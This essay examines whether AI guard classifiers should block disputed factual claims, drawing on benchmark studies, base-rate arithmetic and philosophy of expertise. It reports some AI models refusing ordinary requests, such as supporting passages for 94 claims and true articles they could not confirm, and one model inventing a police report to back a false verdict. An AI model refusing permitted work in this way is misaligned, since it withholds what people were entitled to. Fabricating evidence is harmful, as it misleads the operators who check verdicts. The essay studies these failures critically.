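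The 40% figure applies to the practices that were tested, not to all accepted medicine. Trials are expensive, and researchers mostly spend the money on practices that somebody already doubts. Nobody runs a trial to test whether people with type 1 diabetes need insulin, for example. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. Suppose doctors use 10,000 practices, researchers test the 500 most doubtful, and 200 fail (all invented numbers). Those 200 are 40% of the tested practices but only 2% of all practices, not counting any bad practices that nobody has tested.

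The rate at which all accepted claims are overturned is also the wrong one for a filter, though, because a filter acts when somebody contradicts the accepted view. People argue with chatbots about vaccines, diets and drugs, and rarely about matters such as whether blood circulates. Many of their challenges are clearly false, such as the claim that bleach cures COVID-19. But when informed people dispute an accepted view, that view is more like the practices that researchers chose to test, so it is probably more likely to be overturned than a typical accepted claim. Nobody seems to have measured how much more likely.

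Blocking only claims that contradict strong evidence may not avoid the problem. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, gives two reasons. The study reuses 395 reversals from the 2019 list as examples of claims that once seemed well supported and are now considered false, and grades the earlier support for nearly all of them as high. A filter that trusted those grades would have blocked the critics who turned out to be right. The study also asked 22 open-weight models to state how strong the evidence for various clinical claims was, and their answers were no better than chance.

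### Three ways for a filter to fall behind

A filter may still apply the old view after experts and authorities have changed their minds, because its knowledge, training labels and written policy can each go out of date separately.

The most obvious problem is the classifier's knowledge cutoff. Llama Guard 4 has a cutoff of August 2024, so an operator who still runs it in December 2026 is relying on information more than two years old. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the CIA considers a research-related origin of COVID-19 more likely than a natural one. The CIA took that position after the cutoff, so the classifier could easily score this accurate report as a conspiracy theory.

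Raising the threshold may not help, because models can be as confident about outdated facts as about current ones. For *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six general-purpose models, with training cutoffs from 2022 to 2024, who held various offices, coached teams or owned companies. Standard methods for detecting uncertainty or error did about as well as chance at identifying which facts had changed since training. A detector trained for this purpose did much better, so the problem may be solvable, but the detector needs access to the model's internal activations. The researchers did not test guard classifiers.

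Training labels can be out of date even if the model is new. If an annotator followed the WHO in April 2020 and labelled "COVID-19 is airborne" as misinformation, a classifier trained on that dataset in 2026 would still learn that label. Test labels can also go out of date, and then the developer will see a high score for agreeing with outdated answers.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular tests of factual accuracy for outdated answers. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and compared the official answer keys with current answers from the web. In July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the keys' answers to these questions were out of date. One test still gave China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" lost a point. GPT-4o-mini lost points for current answers on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive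 questions, depending on the test.

These percentages don't apply to whole benchmarks, since most facts in them may never change. In a manual check, about 10% of the answers from the researchers' search tool did not match the evidence it had found. A new head of government is also a much simpler change than a shift in scientific opinion. But the study shows that widely used answer keys can stay wrong for years.

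A written policy is the easiest of the three to update because somebody only has to edit a sentence, as Facebook did when it dropped its ban on "man-made" claims. Noticing that the sentence needs editing is harder. NVIDIA's category "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" has no sentence to edit, so an operator who wants to change what it covers would have to add a rule or retrain the model.

### When the model has the new guidance

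The natural remedy is to give the model the latest guidance and tell it to use that instead of its memory. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Its benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to medical recommendations, extracted by comparing older and newer versions of clinical guidelines. Some added a recommendation, while others removed or replaced one, altered a dose, or changed which patients it covered.

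In the main test, each model received the old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline, and wrote a current recommendation. GPT-5 then graded whether the answer recognised the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it fully incorporated the new guidance. Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug from age 65, and now recommends it from age 50 except for people with kidney disease. A model that writes "offer the drug from age 50" has recognised the change but left out the exception.

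Here are four of the 14 models:

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

For more than a fifth of the changes, even the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to fully incorporate the new guidance it was given. Larger models generally did better, but the gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it did not shrink significantly with size within any model family. Qwen3-4B had particular trouble when one recommendation replaced another, recognising 94.5% of these changes but fully incorporating only 41.1%.

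Some of the omissions were harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the change, and that 61 of those 144 were clinically wrong. Telling the model to prioritise the new evidence raised its clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%, but had no clear effect on how often it fully incorporated the change.

ChronoEvo tested written recommendations, not guard classifiers, so its results may overstate or understate a filter's errors. A filter mostly has to recognize that old advice no longer holds, which is closer to what the recognition score measures, and doesn't have to reproduce every exception in a guideline. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content, so most of its failures were omissions and other errors that might not affect a filter. But guard classifiers tend to be small, so the lower rows of the table are probably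 a better guide to their performance than GPT-5.6 Sol's results. A filter that missed the exception for kidney disease could also block a correct warning about it.

One weakness of the benchmark is that GPT-5 extracted the changes, checked them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect every stage. However, the clinicians agreed with GPT-5 fairly well, and a second grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, found nearly the same gap.

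### Dates and searches

Defenders of blocking can fairly reply to much of this that most accepted claims don't change. The claim that drinking bleach is dangerous, for example, was accepted in 2020 and still is. But the claim that COVID-19 is not airborne would surely have failed Vickers's 95% test in March 2020. An operator who relied on that test would seldom have to reverse a verdict, but could not rule on most contested claims.

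Another reply is to attach a date to each verdict. "False" then becomes "false on the evidence available on March 28, 2020", which later evidence can't contradict in the same way. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese benchmark this way in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They took 85 questions about misleading information from social media, collected 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers, and had annotators judge each claim as of a stated date. For 46% of the questions, the answer could change over time. Telling the models the date changed some models' scores but not others', so including a date in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

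With dates, an operator could at least see which verdicts are due for rechecking. Dates would help less for the person whose answer the filter has blocked, because that person sees neither the claim nor the date. Rechecking also costs money. The Japanese team paid about $7.50 per claim for human annotation, which is affordable for Meta's list of 80 claims but not for millions of chatbot answers.

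The remaining reply is retrieval, in which the filter searches for current evidence before it decides. This should help with simple changes, such as a new voting rule, but it works less well when the model is confidently wrong. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, asked seven models to judge claims several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. When then given accurate evidence, the models corrected only about 25% to 44% of their confident mistakes.

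Bad evidence could also lead the models to abandon correct answers. When researchers showed altered evidence to models that were confident and right, the models kept the right verdict only 30% to 72% of the time. These were mostly older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, and their results varied widely, so newer models may well do better. Jiang and colleagues saw a related problem in a test that supplies a passage with each question. Many of the passages were out of date, which made the models more likely to give old answers.

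Better models won't solve the problem if the most authoritative source is wrong. On March 28, 2020, a filter with perfect retrieval would, within minutes, have found the post in which the WHO denied that COVID-19 was airborne and started blocking claims that it was. A wider search might also have turned up the CDC's precautions, and a careful model could have classified the evidence as inconclusive. Niwa and colleagues' annotators judged the evidence inconclusive for 29% of their claims, but a guard classifier that can output only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot report that result.

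## How often filters are wrong

A filter with up-to-date knowledge can still misjudge a claim. Premise 3 of the argument for blocking is that filters make a tolerable number of mistakes. Appeals data can't show whether this is true, since YouTube's appeal figures for 2020 were consistent with almost any error rate. Researchers get better evidence by running a classifier on examples they have already labelled.

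### Llama Guard 4 on 100,000 answers

In Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 1% of them break the policy. At those rates, the classifier would catch 690 of the 1,000 violations and miss 310. It would also flag 10,890 of the 99,000 acceptable answers, so only about 6% of the answers it flagged would actually break the policy.

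The same classifier looks much better if violations are more common:

| | 1% violations | 10% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 690 | 6,900 |
| Violations missed | 310 | 3,100 |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 10,890 | 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 6% | about 41% |

An alarm is more likely right than wrong only if violations make up more than about 14% of the answers, which is probably far more than most chatbots produce. In the seven other languages that Meta tested, the filter caught an average of 43% of violations and wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable answers. If 1% of answers were violations, about 13% of the alarms in those languages would be right.

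According to the model card on Hugging Face, Meta calculated these averages across thirteen equally weighted hazard categories. Only two of them, defamation and elections, explicitly depend on whether a claim is true. The card has no separate results for those two, so readers can't work out from it how many true claims Llama Guard 4 would block. Given Meta's warning about these categories, the classifier is probably worse at them than at recognising erotica, for example.

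### A benchmark of 14 guard models

Independent tests are useful because the developer did not choose the examples. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 text samples, 54.7% of them unsafe. The table shows seven of the models, including MD-Judge, which had the best recall on health misinformation. The false positive rates were calculated from the published recall and precision.

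| Model | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Recall on health misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% | 82.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% | 73.8% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% | 77.8% |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 73.2% | 31% | 85.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% | 54.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% | 57.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% | 22.0% |

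Llama Guard 4 had the same false positive rate in this test as in Meta's but only half the recall, partly because nearly three quarters of the unsafe samples came from a collection of toxic web text. Llama Guard's categories don't include profanity, and the model caught only 12% of it. A classifier can work as its developer intended and still score poorly on a test that defines "unsafe" differently.

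The precision figures look reassuring mainly because more than half of the samples were unsafe. If Qwen3Guard kept the same recall and false positive rate on traffic where only 1% of items were violations, fewer than 2% of the items it flagged would be actual violations.

Health misinformation is the only kind of false claim in the benchmark. Harsh and colleagues removed the misinformation samples from two of their source datasets because they considered misinformation an accountability problem rather than a safety problem. Average recall on the health samples was 57%, and the weakest model, a small hate-speech detector, caught under 6%.

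A bigger problem with the health results is that the benchmark did not measure wrongful flags on true health claims, the error that matters most here. All 35,938 safe samples came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of web snippets that an automated scorer had rated for toxicity. The researchers counted a snippet as safe if its highest score was 0.5 or lower. These samples test whether a classifier overreacts to mildly rude text, but they were not chosen to include true statements about vaccines or drugs. A classifier that flagged every sentence about vaccines would do very well on health recall and lose almost nothing elsewhere.

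Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on one decision about its middle label, "controversial", which marks content whose harmfulness is disputed. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe. Counting it as safe gives very different results:

| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 46.75% | 89.12% | 7% |
| Unsafe | 83.97% | 68.79% | 46% |

The same model moves from tenth place to first between the two rows. The researchers justify their choice by saying that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. That may be right for threats of violence, but applying it to health claims means assuming how bad it is to hide something true.

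### Requests for false articles

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on false claims. The researchers built GlobalLies, their dataset, from claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false. They turned each claim into a request for an article and replaced the names of people and places with blanks. Filling the blanks with names from 195 countries gave them 83,660 requests in each of eight languages.

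Here is the share of requests that the classifiers flagged in three of the languages:

| Classifier | English | Urdu | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 4.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 6.1% | 10.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.6% | 50.3% | 9.1% |
| ShieldGemma, with a misinformation policy | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than half of the English requests and fewer than a tenth of the same requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Khan and colleagues attribute Llama Guard 3's improvement over earlier versions mainly to its new defamation category. Many of the requests it didn't flag don't fit any of its categories. One was for an article about how full-time jobs were falling throughout the Biden administration. That claim is false, but it doesn't defame anyone or mislead voters about how to vote.

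Missing categories can't be the whole explanation. The researchers gave ShieldGemma a policy against claims that are demonstrably false, contradict scientific consensus or promote unsupported conspiracy theories, and it still flagged only 6% in English. Its developers had trained it for other hazards, and adding a written rule evidently didn't make it a fact-checker.

The classifiers saw only false requests in this test, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a classifier is good. A classifier that objected to every request naming a politician could outperform Llama Guard 3. Because the claims were produced by filling in blanks, nobody had checked most of them individually. Two of the researchers looked up a sample of 50 and agreed that two of the claims could be read as true.

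Khan and colleagues did use true claims in a separate test of retrieval. They wrote 400 requests for articles about real events, and added a step that searched the web, read the top five documents, and classified each request as factual or non-factual. The main model wrote the article only if this step classified the request as factual. This reduced the rate of false articles by up to 53%, but it also blocked many true ones, which the model had nearly always written without the search.

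The reason seems to be that the search often found too little. The model's instructions were to answer "factual" if the documents supported the request and "non-factual" if they contradicted it, but they did not cover documents that did neither. The model tended to refuse requests it could not confirm. The web has more pages about some countries than others. Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States, and it was often better when the search used the region's language, though it stayed low in Igbo. A true report from Cameroon may therefore be more likely to fail than a true one from Ohio because fewer websites covered it.

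### How accurate are AI fact-checkers?

Until recently, large general models were not a very promising alternative to guard classifiers, which are usually small. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of five models, at 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. All five models misjudged claims stated as facts more often than claims phrased as opinions.

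GPT-4o also had the highest average accuracy, 76%, on *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 20,000 Chinese rumours and genuine news items. When models gave flawed explanations, the most common fault was making up facts. Asked about an invented story of a butcher who killed 12 people over a land dispute, one model said that it was true and that a police report confirmed it. An operator who relied on such an explanation to check the verdict would wrongly conclude that the verdict was correct.

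Newer models are better, but their accuracy depends heavily on the evidence they get. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from the open web and 55 from social media posts about climate change. The model judged them with no added evidence, with passages from a simple keyword search, and with evidence that human annotators had selected.

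| What the model received | Accuracy on web claims | Accuracy on climate claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Keyword search results | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On the web claims, poor search results were far worse than none. Letting the model request a second search when it was unsure raised accuracy only from 38.1% to 47.6%. A good commercial search engine would surely do better than keyword matching, so the 38.1% shows how much bad retrieval can hurt, not what a careful operator would get. With so few claims, the gap between 81.0% and 87.3% is only four answers.

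The researchers had two Claude models review 40 errors made by the systems in the study, and both classed 38% as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. This suggests the real accuracy is somewhat higher than measured, though models from one company may share blind spots.

The study's results are more troubling for "conflicting evidence", the label closest to "contested". The main systems, which did not include Claude Opus 4.8, could hardly predict it. On the web claims, two of them never identified it correctly. They tended to answer "refuted" instead. A filter built this way would label many open disputes false. The researchers suspect that the label itself is part of the problem, because it covers both evidence that really conflicts and claims that select evidence from one side.

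Models can rate claims much more accurately if they are given summaries of existing fact-checks. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's rating of more than 6,000 claims on its six-point scale. Without search, the standard models had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six ratings. Models designed to reason at length did little better. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot and Google's not at all. But when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

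Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary about the claim being checked was among the top three results 96% of the time. So the models mostly had to find the right article and copy its rating. This would help a filter deal with old rumours, but it wouldn't help much with claims that nobody has checked yet. For a contested claim, the filter would just enforce the fact-checker's view.

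A model can also give one verdict far too often. Usmanova and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, answered "refuted" for more than 85% of the claims in a set of climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia, although fewer than 20% had that label. If an operator had blocked every claim the model marked as refuted, more than three quarters of the blocks would have been mistakes.

A filter's accuracy also depends on the size of its model. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), the very small GPT 5.4 Nano did no better than chance at verifying facts on the datasets tested, unlike larger models in the same family. An operator who wants to screen every answer cheaply has a strong reason to choose a model of about that size.

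### Agreement with human fact-checkers

Most of these studies count a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with a human fact-checker, but fact-checkers also disagree with each other. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts from X. Grok-3, the AI model that X's users could ask about a post, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

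By that measure, Grok was nearly as good as another professional, and the 58% figure doesn't mean it was right only 58% of the time. But if three experts often can't agree on a rating, a filter's operator has no obvious way to tell which of the model's verdicts are mistakes, so matching the experts doesn't make those verdicts safe to enforce.

Wack and Warren's own data show how much the base rate depends on which claims a system receives. They collected nearly 48,000 requests for Grok to check a post, typically worded like "is this true?" Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Excluding claims it couldn't resolve, a second AI system agreed with 84% of the sampled "true" verdicts and 80% of the sampled "false" ones.

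If about half of the doubted posts are false, a classifier with Llama Guard 4's error rates would be right in about 86% of its alarms, compared with 6% in the example of 100,000 answers. A classifier that would be terrible at screening everything can therefore work quite well in a tool that people consult when they are suspicious. Going by Grok's judgments, suspicion is also a poor guide to falsehood, since roughly half of the posts that people doubted enough to ask about were accurate.

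### Refusing to argue one side

A model that gathers evidence can also favour one side before it reaches a verdict. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) studies a fact-checking system in which a language model first writes imaginary passages about a claim. The system then searches for real documents that resemble those passages and uses the documents to reach a verdict.

The researchers told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write passages supporting each of 500 claims, and then passages refuting them. It refused to write at least one of the supporting passages for 94 claims, nearly one in five, but refused to write refuting passages for only two. It wouldn't support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but it also wouldn't support a claim that leaked documents showed the Trump administration accusing the singer Billie Eilish of destroying the country, which has little to do with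 safety.

Many of these refusals are understandable, since the full system judged two thirds of the claims false and a model has good reason not to write propaganda for false ones. But the passages were only search aids. Anyone checking whether a claim is false should look for the best evidence in its favour, and that evidence is harder to find if the model won't describe it.

The effect on the verdicts was small. The supporting and refuting versions had only about 42% of their combined search results in common, yet the share of claims judged "supported" or "refuted" stayed within four percentage points of the standard system's. The supporting version produced slightly more "supported" verdicts despite the refusals. So although this study is good evidence of a one-sided search, it is weak evidence that such a search leads to one-sided blocking.

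It also provides little evidence about contested claims, because the standard system put only 12 of the 500 in the "conflicting evidence" category. The risk seems greatest for a minority view with some real support, such as airborne spread of COVID-19 in March 2020, because the evidence for such a view is harder to find than the official denial.

### How sure should a filter be?

Even with a reliable estimate of how likely a claim is to be false, an operator still has to decide what probability justifies blocking it. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is false, *L* the loss from blocking it if it is true, and *H* the harm from passing it if it is false. Suppose the operator can only block or pass the claim.

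Blocking causes a loss only if the claim is true, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. Passing causes harm only if the claim is false, so its expected harm is *p* × *H*. Blocking is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

Adding *p* × *L* to both sides gives *p* × (*L* + *H*) > *L*, so the operator should block when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*)

With invented values for *L* and *H*, the rule gives very different thresholds:

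| Claim | *L* | *H* | Block if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is safe to switch on a fan during a gas leak | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A common drug has a dangerous side effect | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A vaccine trial had faulty records | 9 | 1 | 90% |

This applies the earlier test of whether blocking does more good than harm to a single claim rather than a filter's average alarm. At a precision of 6%, acting on the average alarm does more good than harm only if a false claim that gets through does at least 16 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

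Experts surveyed on the pandemic's origin gave a research accident an average probability of 21%, so the claim that "the virus leaked from a laboratory" would have about a 79% chance of being false. Under the rule, two operators who accept this estimate can still make different decisions. One who thinks a wrongful block is as bad as a wrongful pass has a threshold of 50% and blocks the claim. One who thinks a wrongful block is four times as bad has a threshold of 80% and narrowly allows it.

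The rule also requires a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Suppose a developer adjusts a classifier on a test set in which half the claims are false, so that 90% of the claims scoring 0.9 really are false. Such a score is then nine times as common among false claims as among true ones. If only 1% of the operator's traffic is false, there are 99 true claims for every false one, and the probability that a claim scoring 0.9 is false drops to

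9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

If an operator set the threshold at 0.9 to be 90% sure that a claim is false, most of the blocked claims would be true. Operators can correct for this only if they know roughly what share of their own traffic is false.

The same arithmetic applies to Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. In the 14-model benchmark, counting that label as unsafe adds about 20 correct flags and 18 wrongful ones per 100 samples, which is worthwhile even if a miss is slightly less bad than a wrongful flag. If 1% of samples were violations and the error rates stayed the same, it would add about 370 correct flags and 38,700 wrongful ones per 100,000 samples. A miss would then have to be more than 100 times as bad as a wrongful flag to justify it. Ordinary text would probably produce fewer wrongful flags than snippets from a toxicity dataset, but there would have to be vastly fewer to reverse the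 conclusion.

### Thresholds and value judgements

Philosophers of science made a version of this argument long before classifiers existed. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

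In the blocking rule, *L* and *H* describe how bad the two mistakes are, and measuring the evidence can't determine either value. Someone who picks 0.5 because it is the software's default is still treating the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. Jeffrey also noted that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. A probability high enough for choosing a research topic may be far too low for choosing a treatment, so no single threshold for accepting the hypothesis suits every decision.

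Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 80% must first decide that the evidence for that number is good enough, which is the same kind of judgement made one step earlier. This seems right, but it weakens the reply less than it might appear to, because reporting 80% when the right figure is 75% usually matters much less than announcing that the question is settled.

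Heather Douglas found value judgements even earlier, in the data used to calculate probabilities. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she discussed studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Calling every borderline slide a tumour risks overregulating a chemical, while calling none of them a tumour risks exposing people to a poison.

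Annotators face the same problem when they label training examples for a guard classifier. If their instructions tell them to mark doubtful health claims as misinformation "to be safe", the classifier learns to give all similar claims higher scores. An operator who later chooses a careful threshold can't see or undo the annotators' choice.

Jeffrey's division of labour still suits a company that sells classifiers, which can supply a well-tested probability and let each operator choose the threshold. But this only moves Rudner's problem to the operator. A scientist can stop after publishing an estimate, whereas a blocking filter has to either block or allow every claim. Defenders of blocking can fairly add that an operator who never blocks has also made a value judgement, by treating every wrongful block as worse than any harm a false claim could do.

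Douglas also held that values can help determine how much evidence is enough but can't replace evidence. An operator who estimates that a piece of advice about gas leaks has only a 5% chance of being false may reasonably block it, because false advice could kill somebody. But by the same estimate, a notice calling the advice "misinformation" would have a 95% chance of being wrong.

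## Who may settle a disputed fact

Even when an operator has tested a filter well and chosen its threshold carefully, somebody still has to decide that the filter may overrule its users. Premise 4 of the argument for blocking is that the operator is entitled to make this decision. People usually defend this premise on the grounds that the operator relies on doctors and scientists, who know more than the user does.

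This defence treats three separate questions as one: who is likely to be right, whom a reader has reason to believe, and who may stop others from hearing a claim. A pharmacist probably knows better than a customer whether two drugs interact, and the customer has good reason to believe the pharmacist, but that doesn't entitle the pharmacist to remove a library book that contradicts this advice.

### Choosing between experts

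Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other without becoming an expert too. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each
- what third parties think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

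All five are imperfect. Laypeople can't check most of an expert's premises. They may notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other never does, but a good debater can fake this. Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

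He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because many claims that only experts can judge today will be easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will know.

Counting heads is less reliable than it looks. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims in her field and 20% of false ones (invented numbers). Her endorsement is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it moves a claim from even odds to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A second expert's agreement multiplies the odds again, by

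P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first agrees and the claim is false)

If the second expert is equally good and has investigated independently, this ratio is also 4, so the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability rises to 94%. If the second expert repeats whatever the first believes, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%, however many others do the same.

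In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about followers isn't always true. It could fail when followers are good at choosing whom to follow, because their choice is then itself evidence.

Agreement among filters adds little evidence unless they judge a claim independently. If five platforms remove a claim because the WHO calls it false, a reader who sees them agree learns little more than the WHO's opinion.

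### Taking somebody's word for it

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a reader who has found a good expert should defer strongly. On her view, when the reader realises that such an authority believes something, she should adopt the belief, and the authority's view should replace her own reasons instead of being added to them. This holds whatever the belief is, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the reader would have had reason to believe that.

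On Zagzebski's view, my own judgement makes somebody an authority for me. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* explains, I have to judge conscientiously that believing the authority is more likely to give me a belief that survives my own reflection than working it out myself. Zagzebski thinks even thermometers and GPS systems are authorities in this basic sense, so an accurate guard classifier could presumably be one too.

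Some philosophers think this is too much deference. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that replacing all of one's own reasons causes problems. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) objects that Zagzebski adapts an argument about political authority, which differs significantly from authority over belief. A law binds people even if they think it is mistaken, whereas a doctor's opinion only gives them a reason to believe something.

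But even if Zagzebski is right, her theory doesn't justify blocking by a filter's operator. She argues that believing on authority follows from governing oneself, so the reader has to be the one who decides to defer. Someone who trusts a GPS can still check it against the road signs and stop trusting it if it misdirects her. A blocking filter removes the information its users would need to check it. They often can't tell what it withheld, so they can't judge whether they would do better without it.

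### Mill against the paternalists

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against blocking. Mill argues, roughly, that anyone who suppresses an opinion could be wrong about it, however certain they feel. He holds that people are entitled to rely on a belief because others have been free to attack it and have failed. Suppression ends that test, so someone who silences an opinion because it is false weakens their own grounds for calling it false.

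One objection is that everybody has to act on beliefs that might be wrong, as surgeons do when they operate and courts do when they send people to prison. Mill replied that acting on a belief is very different from forbidding others to refute it. A health ministry, for example, can vaccinate millions of children while its critics go on publishing.

John Stuart Mill also allowed exceptions to free speech. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Telling a person in a kitchen full of gas to switch on the fan is like addressing the mob, because no one has time to answer. The claim that physical distancing achieves little is more like the newspaper article.

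The weak point in Mill's case is his hope that people who hear both sides will tend towards the truth. Goldman, who also wrote about choosing experts, challenged this in his 1991 paper *Epistemic Paternalism*. Judges often keep hearsay and a defendant's past crimes from the jury, because jurors may give such evidence too much weight. If jurors reach the truth more often when they hear less, people who control information have no general duty to pass on everything relevant.

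Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij extended the defence in a 2013 book, also called *Epistemic Paternalism*. He argues that people reason with systematic biases and that overconfidence keeps them from adopting the remedies on their own. Others therefore sometimes have to interfere with their inquiry, without consulting them, to help them get things right. He holds that this is justified only if the evidence makes it highly likely that the people interfered with will end up better off in this respect, and if other reasons, such as moral ones, also favour the interference.

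Goldman's jury example suits his purposes but is a poor model for a filter. A judge who excludes hearsay applies a general rule about a kind of evidence and leaves the verdict to the jurors, while a filter that blocks a claim as false decides the disputed fact itself.

Defenders would do better to compare a filter to a judge who screens scientific testimony, a role Goldman describes in his 2001 paper. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test in American federal courts admitted such testimony only if its methods had gained "general acceptance" in the field. Judges now also consider factors such as peer review. Such a judge does keep weak science away from laypeople. But a guard classifier returns a code such as "S19" without giving reasons, whereas a judge rules after lawyers for both sides have argued, and a higher court can review the ruling. The jury may also still hear two experts with respectable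 methods contradict each other.

Ahlstrom-Vij's condition makes blocking contested claims hard to justify. An operator can show that people are better off without the advice to drink bleach, but nobody can yet show that readers would be closer to the truth without a contested claim, since informed people disagree about what the truth is. The best defence of epistemic paternalism therefore seems to permit blocking in much the same cases as Mill's exception for the mob.

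Neither side considered one good argument for the operator, which is that a chatbot's answers are the operator's own product. Withholding an answer doesn't silence anyone, just as a newspaper doesn't silence a letter's author by declining to print the letter. So an operator needs less justification for withholding its chatbot's answer than for blocking a user's question or removing somebody's post.

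### Deferring to a health authority

Companies usually try to avoid these problems by deferring to an official body. In 2021 YouTube banned claims that approved vaccines cause autism, and in 2023 it described its medical policy as barring content that contradicts local health authorities or the WHO. This has advantages, since a health authority employs specialists and answers to a government, and a video company should not run its own review of vaccine safety.

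Letting an authority settle disputed facts works as long as the authority agrees with the specialists. It failed in 2020, when the WHO denied that COVID-19 was airborne, and again on November 19, 2025, when the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism. The page had described research showing "no link" between them. According to HealthDay (2025), the new version calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause it.

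Specialists objected at once. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* reports that some of the researchers interviewed expected the agency to make more unreliable statements. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) calls the new wording false and cites dozens of high-quality studies, covering millions of people worldwide, that found no causal link.

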